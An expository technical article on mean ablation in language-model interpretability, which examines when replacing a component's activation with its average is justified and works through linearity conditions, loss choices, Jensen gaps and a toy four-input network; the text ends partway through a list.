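# Mean ablation and the assumption that later computation is linear

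## What mean ablation is and which claims rest on it

In mean ablation, a researcher replaces the output of one part of a neural network with that part's average output over some set of inputs, runs the rest of the network as usual, and measures how much the final output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned. Claims about which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour often rest on mean ablation.

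A component is the part of the network that researchers are testing, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a direction in the space of possible outputs. Its activation is the number or vector it outputs on a given input. Ablating a component means replacing its activation to see how the network's output changes without the information the activation carried. The downstream computation is everything the network computes after the component, up to the output or the score that the researcher measures.

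### From a component to the output

Present-day language models are almost all transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token position from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

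rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the stream after layer i, aᵢ is the output of the attention block, and mᵢ is the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between token positions, and its output is the sum of the outputs of several heads that run in parallel. The MLP block is a large set of neurons that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used as the test case in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

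Because all these outputs add up, swapping one head's activation for another vector shifts the residual stream by exactly the difference between the two. The complications start when later layers use the shifted stream. On its way to the output the change passes through four kinds of nonlinear step:

- Normalisation layers, which divide a vector by a measure of its own size. In the common version called RMSNorm, each coordinate xⱼ becomes xⱼ / √(ε + average of x²), where ε is a tiny constant, so a change in one coordinate rescales all the others.
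- The softmax inside each attention head. The head scores the token positions it can draw on, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies these weights by the vectors it moves, and both factors depend on the stream.
- The MLP's activation function. In the Llama 3 models this is SiLU, x·σ(x), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. It is close to zero for strongly negative x and close to x itself for large positive x.
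- The final softmax, which turns the model's logits (one raw score for each token in the vocabulary) into probabilities. An experiment that scores the model on its logits stops short of this step.

The divisor in RMSNorm, the factor σ(x) in SiLU and the attention weights all depend on the input, which makes those three steps nonlinear. Arora and colleagues make each step linear by holding these quantities fixed at their values on one particular input. They use this linearised model only to pick candidate neurons, and run their final tests on the original model. Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their analysis because it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", but that scaling is the nonlinear part of normalisation.

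### Four replacement values

GPT-2 small completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this task, indirect object identification (IOI), and traced it to 26 attention heads. Some of these, the name mover heads, copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the last position, which raises that name's logit. On this prompt, a name mover head's activation at the last position is a vector that favours "John".

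*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), the source of this wording of the prompt, formally defines the common replacements. Here A(x) is the head's activation on prompt x, X′ is another prompt drawn at random, and π(x) is a matched prompt that resembles x but lacks the information the task needs.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | A vector of zeros |
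| Mean | average of A(X′) over many X′ | A blend of the vectors for many different names |
| Resample | A(X′) for one random X′ | The vector from another prompt, where the answer was, say, "Tom" |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | The vector from "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave the apple to" |

Zero, mean and resample ablation all use a value that is independent of x, whereas a counterfactual value depends on x because the matched prompt shares most of its words. Li and Janson point out that a counterfactual value may therefore still carry useful information. (Their own proposal, optimal ablation, finds the replacement constant by training.) *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) both use "resample ablation" for values from a counterfactual prompt, so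 anyone comparing results has to check which method the term refers to in each paper.

Replacing an activation can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes what the activation conveyed about x, here that the answer is "John". Spoofing introduces false information. Here, after resampling, the head favours "Tom", a name that isn't in the sentence. Only the damage from deletion is relevant to whether the head matters, but the measured damage includes both.

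### The reference distribution

To define the mean, the researcher must specify which inputs to average over and at which token positions. The set of inputs is called the reference distribution, and it determines what the ablation removes.

Suppose that a head's activation on every IOI prompt is the sum of a fixed vector n, which signals that some name comes next, and a vector v that identifies the name. The task mean, taken over IOI prompts, is n plus the average of the v's, so ablating with it keeps the signal that a name comes next and removes only the name's identity. If the mean is instead taken over ordinary web text, where the head might output n at one position in fifty, it contains only n/50, and the ablation removes nearly all of the signal as well. A component that only outputs n would therefore appear unimportant under the task mean and important under the web-text mean. Zero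 ablation also removes n, so Miller and colleagues recommend it for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and the task mean for those who take that prediction as given.

Wang and colleagues averaged over the ABC distribution, which uses the same sentence templates as the IOI prompts but fills them with three unrelated names. In every IOI prompt one name occurs twice, so a mean over those prompts would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which the model needs to rule out the wrong name. They also computed a separate mean for each template. The fifth word, for example, can be a verb in one template and a noun in another, so a mean across templates would have blurred grammatical information as well. According to Miller and colleagues, the sample had only about seven prompts per template, and they found that the circuit's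 measured faithfulness rose as they averaged over more.

Later papers use "mean ablation" for quite different procedures. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also studies IOI in GPT-2 small, but pools the activations from all token positions of 96 prompts into one mean per head. For a name mover head, this mixes the last position, where the head acts, with all the others. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, keep a separate mean for every position. Their arithmetic problems are written as symbols, Python code and word problems of different lengths, so they count positions backwards from the answer. They compute the means on problems they do not use for testing. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, average over the whole pretraining distribution. They trained their models only on Python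 code, so this mean should keep what is common to Python in general but lose most of what is specific to any one of their 20 small tasks.

### Two claims and two experiments

To support the claim that a component matters for some behaviour, researchers ablate it, leave the rest of the network unchanged and check whether the behaviour gets worse. Li and Janson measure this effect as the ablation loss gap, the difference in average loss between the ablated and the intact model. They compute both losses against the intact model's predictions, typically using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

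If ablating a component changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two components wired like an OR gate, so that either is enough to produce the output. Ablating one changes nothing, although the network normally uses both.

The more ambitious claim is that a circuit, a small set of components or of connections between them, is enough to carry out the behaviour. To test this, the researcher keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. The IOI circuit comprises 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position in GPT-2 small, so when Wang and colleagues tested it, they replaced the activations at nearly all pairs with averages. Some tests don't ablate everything outside the circuit, though. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running, while Naganna and colleagues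 ablated MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards and left the attention heads and the earlier layers intact.

A misleading replacement value distorts the two experiments differently. When a researcher ablates a single component, the extra damage from spoofing makes that component look more important than it is. When a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit, the same damage makes the circuit look worse than it is. But if the false information happens to push the model toward the right answer, the circuit looks better than it is.

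The usual score for the second experiment is faithfulness: how closely the circuit, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the behaviour of the full model. Arora and colleagues give the formula in its current form, with mean ablation as the standard intervention. Let m be a measure of performance, M the full model, C the circuit with everything else at its mean, and ∅ the model with every candidate component at its mean. Then

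Faithfulness(C) = (E[m(C, x)] − E[m(∅, x)]) / (E[m(M, x)] − E[m(∅, x)])

where E stands for the average over test inputs. One of their tasks is subject-verb agreement: after "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and m is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. If the full model had an average margin of 4, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.65, faithfulness would be 3.15 / 3.5, or 0.9. They pair this with a score they call completeness, which puts the ablated circuit's complement in place of C in the same formula. It should come out near 0, because a network without its circuit should do no better than one with everything ablated. On agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons came close to the ideal on both scores.

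This formula uses the means twice, in the circuit's score and in the baseline ∅, so an unsuitable set of means can shift both the score and the zero point of the scale. The baseline also has to match the experiment. Naganna and colleagues use a formula of the same form, but their baseline ablates all attention heads and all MLP neurons, far more than they ablate when they test a circuit, so a circuit with no neurons in it could score above zero.

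### Why researchers choose the mean

Researchers use mean ablation partly because it is convenient. One pass over the reference inputs gives the mean for every component, and a given input then always produces the same result. Inserting a resampled value takes no more compute, but the result depends on which value is drawn, so a stable estimate requires many draws. Mean ablation also does not require matched prompts, which researchers must design separately for each task and which, according to Li and Janson, may be impossible to construct for some tasks.

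The argument for replacing an activation with its mean rather than zero is that the mean is more plausible. Wang and colleagues call zero arbitrary and note that later parts of the network may rely on a component's average activation as if it were a fixed offset. They also found the results of zero ablation noisy. The mean has the smallest average squared distance of any constant from the activations it replaces, if the reference inputs resemble the test inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation only "slightly more principled" than zero ablation and generally prefer matched prompts.

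Mean ablation also preserves whatever is constant across a task, so a researcher can study how a model chooses between two names without also having to explain how it handles English grammar. Gao and colleagues, who take the mean over all their training data, value it because it disturbs information that a matched prompt would preserve. In one of their tasks, the model must recall whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a matched pair use the same variable name, so replacing activations with those from the other prompt would never disturb the part of the circuit that copies the name. Names differ between pairs, so the mean does disturb that part, and a proposed circuit must include it to pass the test. Gao and colleagues concede that their test is weaker than causal scrubbing, whose developers object to mean ablation. But they expect unusual activations to harm performance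 much more often than they help, so errors should mostly make a proposed circuit look worse than it is.

Most of these arguments are about the activation itself, but the experiment measures the model's output, after the activation's effects have passed through normalisation layers, softmaxes and MLP neurons. A name mover head's mean over several hundred prompts is a mixture of many names, and the head probably never outputs that mixture on a real prompt. Later computation may treat the mixture as the absence of a name, or as something else. When can a constant replace an activation that varies?

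## The condition under which the mean is the right constant

Researchers replaced model inputs with averages before they did the same to internal components. They did this in feature attribution, the study of how much each input contributed to a prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) explains what must be true for the average to be a good replacement. Its method, SHAP, credits each input with the change in the expected prediction when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known. Computing this requires the model's prediction when only some inputs are known, but most models can't run with inputs missing.

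Write z for the full set of inputs, S for the known ones and R for the rest. Lundberg and Lee start from E[f(z) | z_S], the average prediction over all cases that share the known inputs. They then simplify it in two steps:

E[f(z) | z_S] ≈ E_R[f(z_S, z_R)], assuming that the inputs are independent

E_R[f(z_S, z_R)] ≈ f(z_S, E[z_R]), assuming that the model is linear

Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, and the number of rooms is missing for a very large house. The starting expression averages the model's predictions over the room counts of other houses of that size. Under the independence assumption, the average can use the room counts of all houses, so some of the predictions are for very large houses with one room. Under the linearity assumption, a single prediction with the average room count gives the same answer as averaging those predictions.

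In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) fit 26 explanation methods into one framework and argue that only averaging the model's output over the conditional distribution of the removed features is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. On that view, averaging over their marginal distribution approximates the conditional average, and plugging in the mean approximates the marginal average.

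The starting expression is of little use inside a network because, as Li and Janson point out, other neurons in the same layer typically determine a neuron's value almost exactly. Averaging over the values compatible with those neurons would restore something close to the original activation, so the ablation would remove almost nothing. Researchers deliberately break this dependence by inserting a value that carries no information about the input. This makes independence partly a design choice, but they still have to assume that the network's later computation is linear.

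### The result and its proof

Let A be the component's activation on input X, and let f(X, a) be the network's output on X when the constant a replaces A. The normal output is then f(X, A). In an appendix, Li and Janson consider networks of the form

f(X, a) = M(X)a + b(X)

Here M(X) is a matrix of slopes that determines how strongly the output responds to the component on input X, and b(X) is the part of the output that doesn't depend on a. If M(X) is statistically independent of A, and the error is the squared distance between the ablated and the normal output, the best constant is the mean, E[A].

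The proof is short. The term b(X) appears in both outputs and cancels, so the ablation changes the output by M(X)(a − A). Write μ for E[A] and G for E[MᵀM], the average squared slope. Because M is independent of A,

E‖M(a − A)‖² = (a − μ)ᵀG(a − μ) + E[(A − μ)ᵀG(A − μ)]

The cross terms vanish because A − μ averages to zero. Only the first term on the right depends on a. It can't be negative, and it is zero when a = μ. Another constant can do equally well only if its difference from the mean has no effect on the output.

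The second term is the error that remains when the constant is the mean. It grows with the spread of the activation and with the squared slope, as one would want from a measure of importance. No other constant leaves a smaller error, so under these conditions mean ablation adds no avoidable damage from spoofing.

The conditions are looser than requiring the whole network to be linear. For each fixed input, the output has to be a straight-line function of a, the slope must not vary along with A, and the error has to be squared distance. The output can still depend on the text in any way, and the slope can differ from one input to the next. The term b(X) can even be strongly correlated with A, as it would be if several heads wrote the same name into the residual stream. Li and Janson think the straight-line condition fails in most settings, and they warn that the mean can then be an "arbitrarily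 poor point estimate". The numbers in the following examples are illustrations, not measurements from any model.

### When the slope varies with the component

Keep the straight-line response and the squared error, but let the slope be correlated with the activation. Setting the derivative of the expected error to zero gives E[MᵀM]a = E[MᵀM A], so the best constant is

a* = E[MᵀM]⁻¹ E[MᵀM A]

If the inverse exists, the best constant is a weighted average of the activations, with the squared slope as the weight. Where the slope is steep, a given mismatch between the constant a and the activation A changes the output more, so the best constant lies closer to the activations that occur there.

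Suppose A is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the slope is 1 when A = −1 and 3 when A = +1. The mean of A is 0. The average squared slope is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the average of the squared slope times the activation is (−1 + 9)/2 = 4, so the best constant is 4/5 = 0.8. The expected squared error is 5 when the mean replaces A, but 1.8 when the best constant does. Almost two thirds of the error under mean ablation therefore comes from the choice of constant, even though the response is linear on every input.

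The formula also shows that full independence isn't necessary. The mean is still the best constant as long as the squared slope MᵀM is uncorrelated with A.

Such a correlation is easy to imagine in a transformer, because the same tokens determine both the activation and the slope. Suppose a later attention head copies what the component wrote at some position. The slope then includes the attention weight the head gives that position. If other information in the residual stream marks the position as holding a name, and the component is also most active on names, the weight will be high when the activation is large. This correlation violates a form of Lundberg and Lee's independence assumption, because M(X) depends on the parts of the network the researcher left intact, and those parts are related to A even though the replacement is not.

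### When the loss compares probabilities

Squared distance is not the usual loss for language models. Li and Janson, like many others, use the KL divergence from the intact model's probabilities to the ablated model's. The softmax that converts logits to probabilities is nonlinear, so even a component that acts linearly on the logits no longer satisfies the conditions.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and one component's activation is the logit for the first answer against the second. The activation is +6 on a quarter of the inputs and −2 on the rest, so its mean is 0, which gives each answer a probability of 50%. The intact model gives the first answer a probability of 99.8% on a quarter of the inputs and 11.9% on the rest, or 33.9% on average. The best constant is the logit that reproduces this average, about −0.67. The expected KL divergence is 0.362 nats with this constant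 and 0.415 with the mean, which is about 0.053 nats higher (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

A general identity explains these numbers. It holds for the Bregman divergences, a family of loss functions that includes both squared error and KL divergence. In the form that *Learning to Rank With Bregman Divergences and Monotone Retargeting* (2012) gives, with p for the varying output, p̄ for its average and s for any constant output,

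E[D(p‖s)] = E[D(p‖p̄)] + D(p̄‖s)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on s, and the second is zero only when s = p̄. The best constant output is therefore the average output, a result that *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (2022) credits to Banerjee and colleagues (2005). In the example, D(p̄‖s) is the divergence between 33.9% and 50%, which is the 0.053 nats. So the best constant under KL divergence is still an average, but it is an average of the probabilities, whereas mean ablation averages the activations several steps earlier.

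The best constant also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. If the researcher measures KL from the ablated model to the intact one, the best constant output is the normalised geometric mean of the probabilities, according to a list of such results in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023). This is the same as averaging the logits and then applying the softmax. In the two-answer example, the average logit is 0, so the mean is the best constant for this direction. If a paper reports only "KL divergence", readers can't tell which constant was best. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that the outcome of an ablation depends on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution, and that studies often leave these choices implicit.

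The extra loss from using the mean depends heavily on how far the logits vary. If they are a tenth as large, +0.6 and −0.2, the best constant is about −0.004, and using the mean instead adds only two millionths of a nat, out of a total of about 0.014. The difference is so small because the relation between logit and probability is nearly linear over this range.

### When the response is curved

The remaining condition is the straight-line response itself. For a function f that takes only the component as input, the Jensen gap is

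J = E[f(A)] − f(E[A])

This is the difference between the average output and the output at the average activation. It is zero for every linear function. For a curved one, a second-order Taylor expansion around the mean gives an estimate:

J ≈ ½ tr(HΣ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f at the mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix of A. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When A is a single number, the estimate is half the second derivative times the variance. The linear term of the expansion drops out because deviations from the mean average to zero.

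The estimate is a product of curvature and spread, so the mean is safe if either is small. It is safe for a component that hardly varies, even if the function it feeds into is strongly curved, and for a component that varies widely if the function is nearly straight over its range. When the activation is a vector, only curvature in the directions along which it varies contributes, and upward curvature in one direction can cancel downward curvature in another.

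The estimate uses the curvature at one point, but there are also strict bounds. *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* (2026) proves that if A has variance σ² and the second derivative stays between m and M over the whole range of A, then J lies between mσ²/2 and Mσ²/2. *Finite-sample risk bounds for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties* (2017) proves the corresponding statement for vectors, with the total variance in place of σ² and the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian anywhere in the range in place of m and M.

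These bounds are informative for SiLU, the activation function of the Llama 3 models, when its input varies little. SiLU's second derivative is largest at zero, where it equals 0.5, and never falls below about −0.04. The Jensen gap of a single SiLU is therefore at most a quarter of the variance of its input. If the input has a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap can't exceed 0.01. With a standard deviation of 2, the bound is 1, which doesn't rule out much. A whole network contains many such steps in sequence, and its overall curvature has to be measured.

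The estimate can fail badly when the curvature is concentrated in one place. ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose its input is −1 or 3 with equal probability. The function is straight around the mean input, 1, so the estimated Jensen gap is zero. But the outputs are 0 and 3, which average 1.5, while the output at the mean is 1. The true gap is 0.5, because the inputs fall on both sides of the kink at zero. A small second derivative at the mean therefore guarantees a small gap only if the activation also stays close to the mean.

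For any differentiable network and loss, if the mean is the best constant, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to a must be zero there. A nonzero gradient means some nearby constant does better. Li and Janson start from the mean when they search for optimal constants by gradient descent, so their first step in effect tests whether this gradient is zero.

### Best constant, or stand-in for an average of outputs?

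So far the mean has been a candidate for the best single value to insert. Lundberg and Lee's derivation uses it instead to approximate the average prediction over many possible values of the missing inputs. Inserting the mean takes less compute because the model runs once rather than many times.

The same distinction came up in the comments under the post in which Miller and colleagues presented their paper. A reader asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as a way to approximate resample ablation with less compute. A co-author replied that resampling takes no more compute and that it biases the model toward one particular wrong output. The reader explained that they had meant running the model with every resampled value and averaging the results, which takes more compute. They saw mean ablation and ordinary resample ablation as two ways to approximate that average with less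 compute. The averaging procedure computes E[f(x, Y)] and mean ablation computes f(x, E[Y]), where x is the input to the intact part of the network and Y is an activation drawn independently of x.

Linearity is enough for the mean to stand in for resampling. If f(x, a) = M(x)a + b(x), then E[f(x, Y)] equals f(x, E[Y]) for every x, whether or not the slope is correlated with the component's original activation. In the earlier example with slopes 1 and 3, the mean of 0 reproduces the averaged output exactly on each input, even though a constant of 0.8 would leave only about a third of the error that the mean leaves. Researchers who justify the mean by its closeness to resampling are therefore making a different argument from those who justify it as the best constant, and the first argument can hold when the second fails.

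A simple case shows how the error depends on the method. Let the component be the only input to f, let f(A) be a single number, and let V be the variance of f(A). Inserting a constant c always produces the output f(c), and the expected squared error is

E[(f(c) − f(A))²] = V + (f(c) − E[f(A)])²

At c = E[A] the second term is the squared Jensen gap. If f(c) equals E[f(A)] for some c, then that c is the best constant and the error is V. Resampling inserts an independent draw A′. The difference f(A′) − f(A) has an average of zero and a variance of V + V, so the expected squared error is 2V. For the ReLU with inputs −1 and 3, V is 2.25 and J is 0.5:

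| Replacement | Expected squared error | ReLU example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | V + J² | 2.5 |
| One resampled value | 2V | 4.5 |
| Best constant | V, if a constant can produce the average output | 2.25 (c = 1.5) |

Mean ablation therefore gives a smaller error than resampling only when J², the squared Jensen gap, is smaller than V. The extreme case is f(a) = a² with A equal to −1 or +1 with equal probability. The output is always 1, so V is zero and resampling changes nothing, but replacing A with its mean gives an output of 0 and an error of 1. A researcher who used only mean ablation would wrongly conclude that the output depends on which of the two values the component takes.

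The proviso about the best constant matters mainly when the output is a vector. If a single-number output depends continuously on a, and the researcher may insert any value of a, some constant will produce the average output, because f takes values on both sides of it. With two output coordinates, there may be no such constant. Suppose f(a) = (cos a, sin a), which lies on a circle of radius 1, and A makes the output (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability. The average output is the centre of the circle, which no constant can produce. Every constant leaves an expected squared error of 2, the same as resampling. Averaging the outputs of many resampled runs would give the centre and reduce the error to 1.

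The factor of two for resampling is well known in statistics. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) derives it for permutation importance, which shuffles one input variable across the dataset and measures how much worse the predictions get. If the true relationship is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, a variable's importance is twice the variance of its function. This result depends strongly on the additive structure, but sensitivity analysis has a version that allows interactions between inputs. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) gives the part of the output variance that involves a given input, alone or through interactions, as half the variance of the change in output caused by resampling that input. The formula requires independent inputs, and the components of a network are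 not independent.

An experiment on an older kind of network came close to the predicted ratio. *What made you do this?* (2018) trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, to predict from the text of a beer review how highly the reviewer had rated the aroma, on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenters replaced the embedding (the vector that represents a word) of a random word in a random review with either the average embedding of the vocabulary or the embedding of a randomly drawn word. They did this 10,000 times. The change in the prediction had a standard deviation of 0.013 with the mean and 0.018 with random words. The ratio of the squared standard deviations is about 1.9, and a linear response would give 2.

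The match is only rough, because rounding in the two published figures would allow anything from about 1.7 to 2.2, and because the average embedding came from the whole vocabulary while the random words followed their frequency in the training reviews. It is also a favourable case for the linear assumption, since swapping one word in a review usually changes the prediction very little, and most functions are nearly linear over small changes. Replacing the output of a whole attention head, or of every component outside a circuit, can be a far larger change.

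### Why an average effect of zero proves nothing

In the beer experiment, the average change in the prediction was about −0.0007 under both methods, which understates how much some single words matter. The study also searched for small sets of words that were enough on their own to produce a strongly positive or negative prediction. Masking one word from such a set typically lowered the prediction by about 0.011, roughly sixteen times as much.

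When the response is linear, this kind of cancellation is inevitable. With a slope independent of A, the average change in output under mean ablation is

E[M(X)(μ − A)] = E[M(X)] · E[μ − A] = 0

When later computation is linear, the average signed change in the output under mean ablation is zero, however large the slope is. If A is −1 or +1 with equal probability and the slope is 100, ablation raises the output by 100 on half the inputs and lowers it by 100 on the other half. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models credits input j with wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), where wⱼ is the input's weight, and these credits also average to zero over the whole dataset for every input. For a nonlinear function of the component alone, the average change is f(μ) − E[f(A)], or −J. The signed average therefore measures the Jensen gap and gives no information about V, the part that reflects how much the output depends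 on the component.

In most circuit experiments, mean ablation can change the average score even when later computation is linear, because the score depends on the right answer. Suppose a head outputs +1 when the answer is "John" and −1 when it is "Tom", equally often, and adds k times that value to the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Tom". Mean ablation leaves the average of this difference unchanged. But if the score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, the head adds k on every prompt, and mean ablation lowers the average score by k. The slope is then k on "John" prompts and −k on "Tom" prompts, so it is no longer independent of A. The squared slope is k² on every prompt, so the mean is still the best constant.

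Opposite effects on different prompts are more likely to cancel out when a score has no right answer built in. This may have happened in *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a post about Google's Gemma 2 2B model. The post measures how strongly a feature, a learned direction that responds to repeated words, is active on a set of test prompts. Replacing one head's output with its mean over the same prompts changed the feature's activation by only 7%, and the post concludes that the head does not drive the feature. But if the 7% is a change in average activation and the response is close to linear, a head that strongly raises the activation on some prompts and lowers it on others could give the same result.

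Measuring the size of the change on each input before averaging keeps gains on some inputs from cancelling losses on others. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) therefore takes the absolute difference in loss on each pair of prompts. It keeps the sign only when it looks at a single prompt, where the direction of the change is informative.

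## A four-input network in which the average activation misleads

A network small enough to check by hand shows how mean ablation can go wrong when the activation is a vector followed by several thresholds. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built the network in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* to criticise a different method, but it tests mean ablation just as well.

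The network takes an activation h of four numbers, passes it to three hidden units and adds up their outputs to get a score s:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

s = unit 1 + unit 2 + unit 3

A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Only four activations occur naturally, two for each class:

| Natural activation | Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
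|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 1, 0] | A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| [0, 1, 1, 0] | A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| [0, 0, 1, 0] | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first activation, the sums inside the three ReLUs are 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 1 = 0, so only unit 1 contributes to the score. For the second, only unit 2 does. Unit 3 outputs zero for all four activations.

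### A decision that flips through an unused unit

The method that Grant and colleagues criticise with this example is mean-difference patching. A researcher subtracts the average class-B activation from the average class-A activation, adds the difference to a class-B activation and checks whether the network now answers A. Here the difference is [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] − [0, 0, 1, 0.5] = [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5], and it has these effects:

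- [0, 0, 1, 0] becomes [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5]. The sums inside the ReLUs are −0.25, 0 and 0.5, so the score is 0.5, all of it from unit 3.
- [0, 0, 1, 1] becomes [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5]. The sums are 0.25, 0 and −0.5, so the score is 0.25, all of it from unit 1.

Both decisions flip to class A. A researcher who looked only at the output would count two successes, but the first flip depends entirely on a unit that has no effect on any natural decision. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations but becomes active and affects the output under an intervention.

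They then move the patched activations to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, here the line segment between the two class-A activations. Unit 3 becomes inactive and the score drops to zero, and they take this as confirmation that the unnatural part of the patch caused the flip. But in both cases the nearest point is [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], the class-A mean. The score may instead have dropped because the network doesn't classify even the exact average of class A as class A.

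### Mean ablation in the same network

Suppose a researcher wants to remove the information about which class-A activation occurred, but keep the information that the class is A. The natural choice is the mean over class-A inputs, just as a mean over name prompts keeps the signal that some name comes next. With [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] in place, the units output

unit 1 = ReLU(0.375 + 0.125 − 0.5) = 0

unit 2 = ReLU(0.5 − 0.5) = 0

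unit 3 = ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0

The score is 0, so the network outputs B. The natural class-A scores average 0.375, and a linear network would have given the mean activation that same score. Here the mean contains half of each class-A activation, which is too little to push unit 1 or unit 2 over its threshold.

The score is exactly zero only because of the numbers in the example. Every other point on the segment between the two class-A activations has a positive score. If the first activation made up 60% of class A, the mean would be [0.6, 0.4, 1, 0] and its score would be 0.05, which is high enough to give the right class but far below the average natural score of 0.35.

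Now take the mean over all four activations, assuming that they are equally common. It is [0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.25], and the sums inside the ReLUs are

unit 1: 0.1875 + 0.0625 + 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.125

unit 2: 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25

unit 3: 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.75

All are negative, so the score is again 0, while the natural scores average (0.25 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.1875. The Jensen gap is therefore 0.1875, and its square is 0.0352. The average squared score is (0.0625 + 0.25)/4 = 0.0781, and subtracting 0.1875² leaves a variance of 0.0430. With the error formulas derived earlier for a single-number output, this gives:

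| Replacement | Expected squared error | The network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, [0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.25] | 0.0430 + 0.0352 = 0.078 | Always B |
| One resampled activation | 2 × 0.0430 = 0.086 | A or B, equally often |
| Best constant, such as [0.875, 0.125, 1, 0] | 0.043 | Always A |

Mean ablation does slightly better than resampling, but 45% of its error comes from the choice of constant. The best constant produces a score of 0.1875, which is the natural average.

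No constant makes this network undecided, because every possible score means either A or B. With any constant, the network classifies two of the four inputs correctly, and the choice of constant determines which two. With the mean, it misclassifies both class-A inputs and classifies both class-B inputs correctly, so a researcher who tested only one class would see either complete failure or no effect. The network gives the same definite answer for the mean as for a natural class-B activation, even though the mean was supposed to represent missing information.

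Researchers more often ablate one component and leave its neighbours intact. If h₁ alone is the component, its mean is 0.25, and replacing it has these effects:

| Natural activation | After ablating h₁ | Natural score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 1, 0] | [0.25, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 |
| [0, 1, 1, 0] | [0.25, 1, 1, 0] | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| [0, 0, 1, 0] | [0.25, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | [0.25, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.1875 |

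The first activation loses the feature that made it class A, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. In the second row, the extra 0.25 comes from unit 3, so mean ablation has activated the hidden pathway. In the last row, a class-B activation becomes class A because h₁ and h₄ together push unit 1 over its threshold.

The mean of a whole activation always lies in the convex hull of the natural activations, though it may lie where none of them do. If a researcher replaces only part of the activation, the result can fall outside the hull. Here h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 for every natural activation, and therefore everywhere in the hull, but it is 1.25 for the ablated activation in the second row. Grant and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If the natural activations fill a convex region other than a box with sides parallel to the axes, swapping coordinates between some of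 them produces a combination that never occurs naturally.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call an activation divergent if it lies outside the set of natural activations for the intended class. They tested three common methods on Llama-based language models:

- mean-difference patching
- sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features
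- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction or subspace whose value researchers can swap between two inputs to change the output

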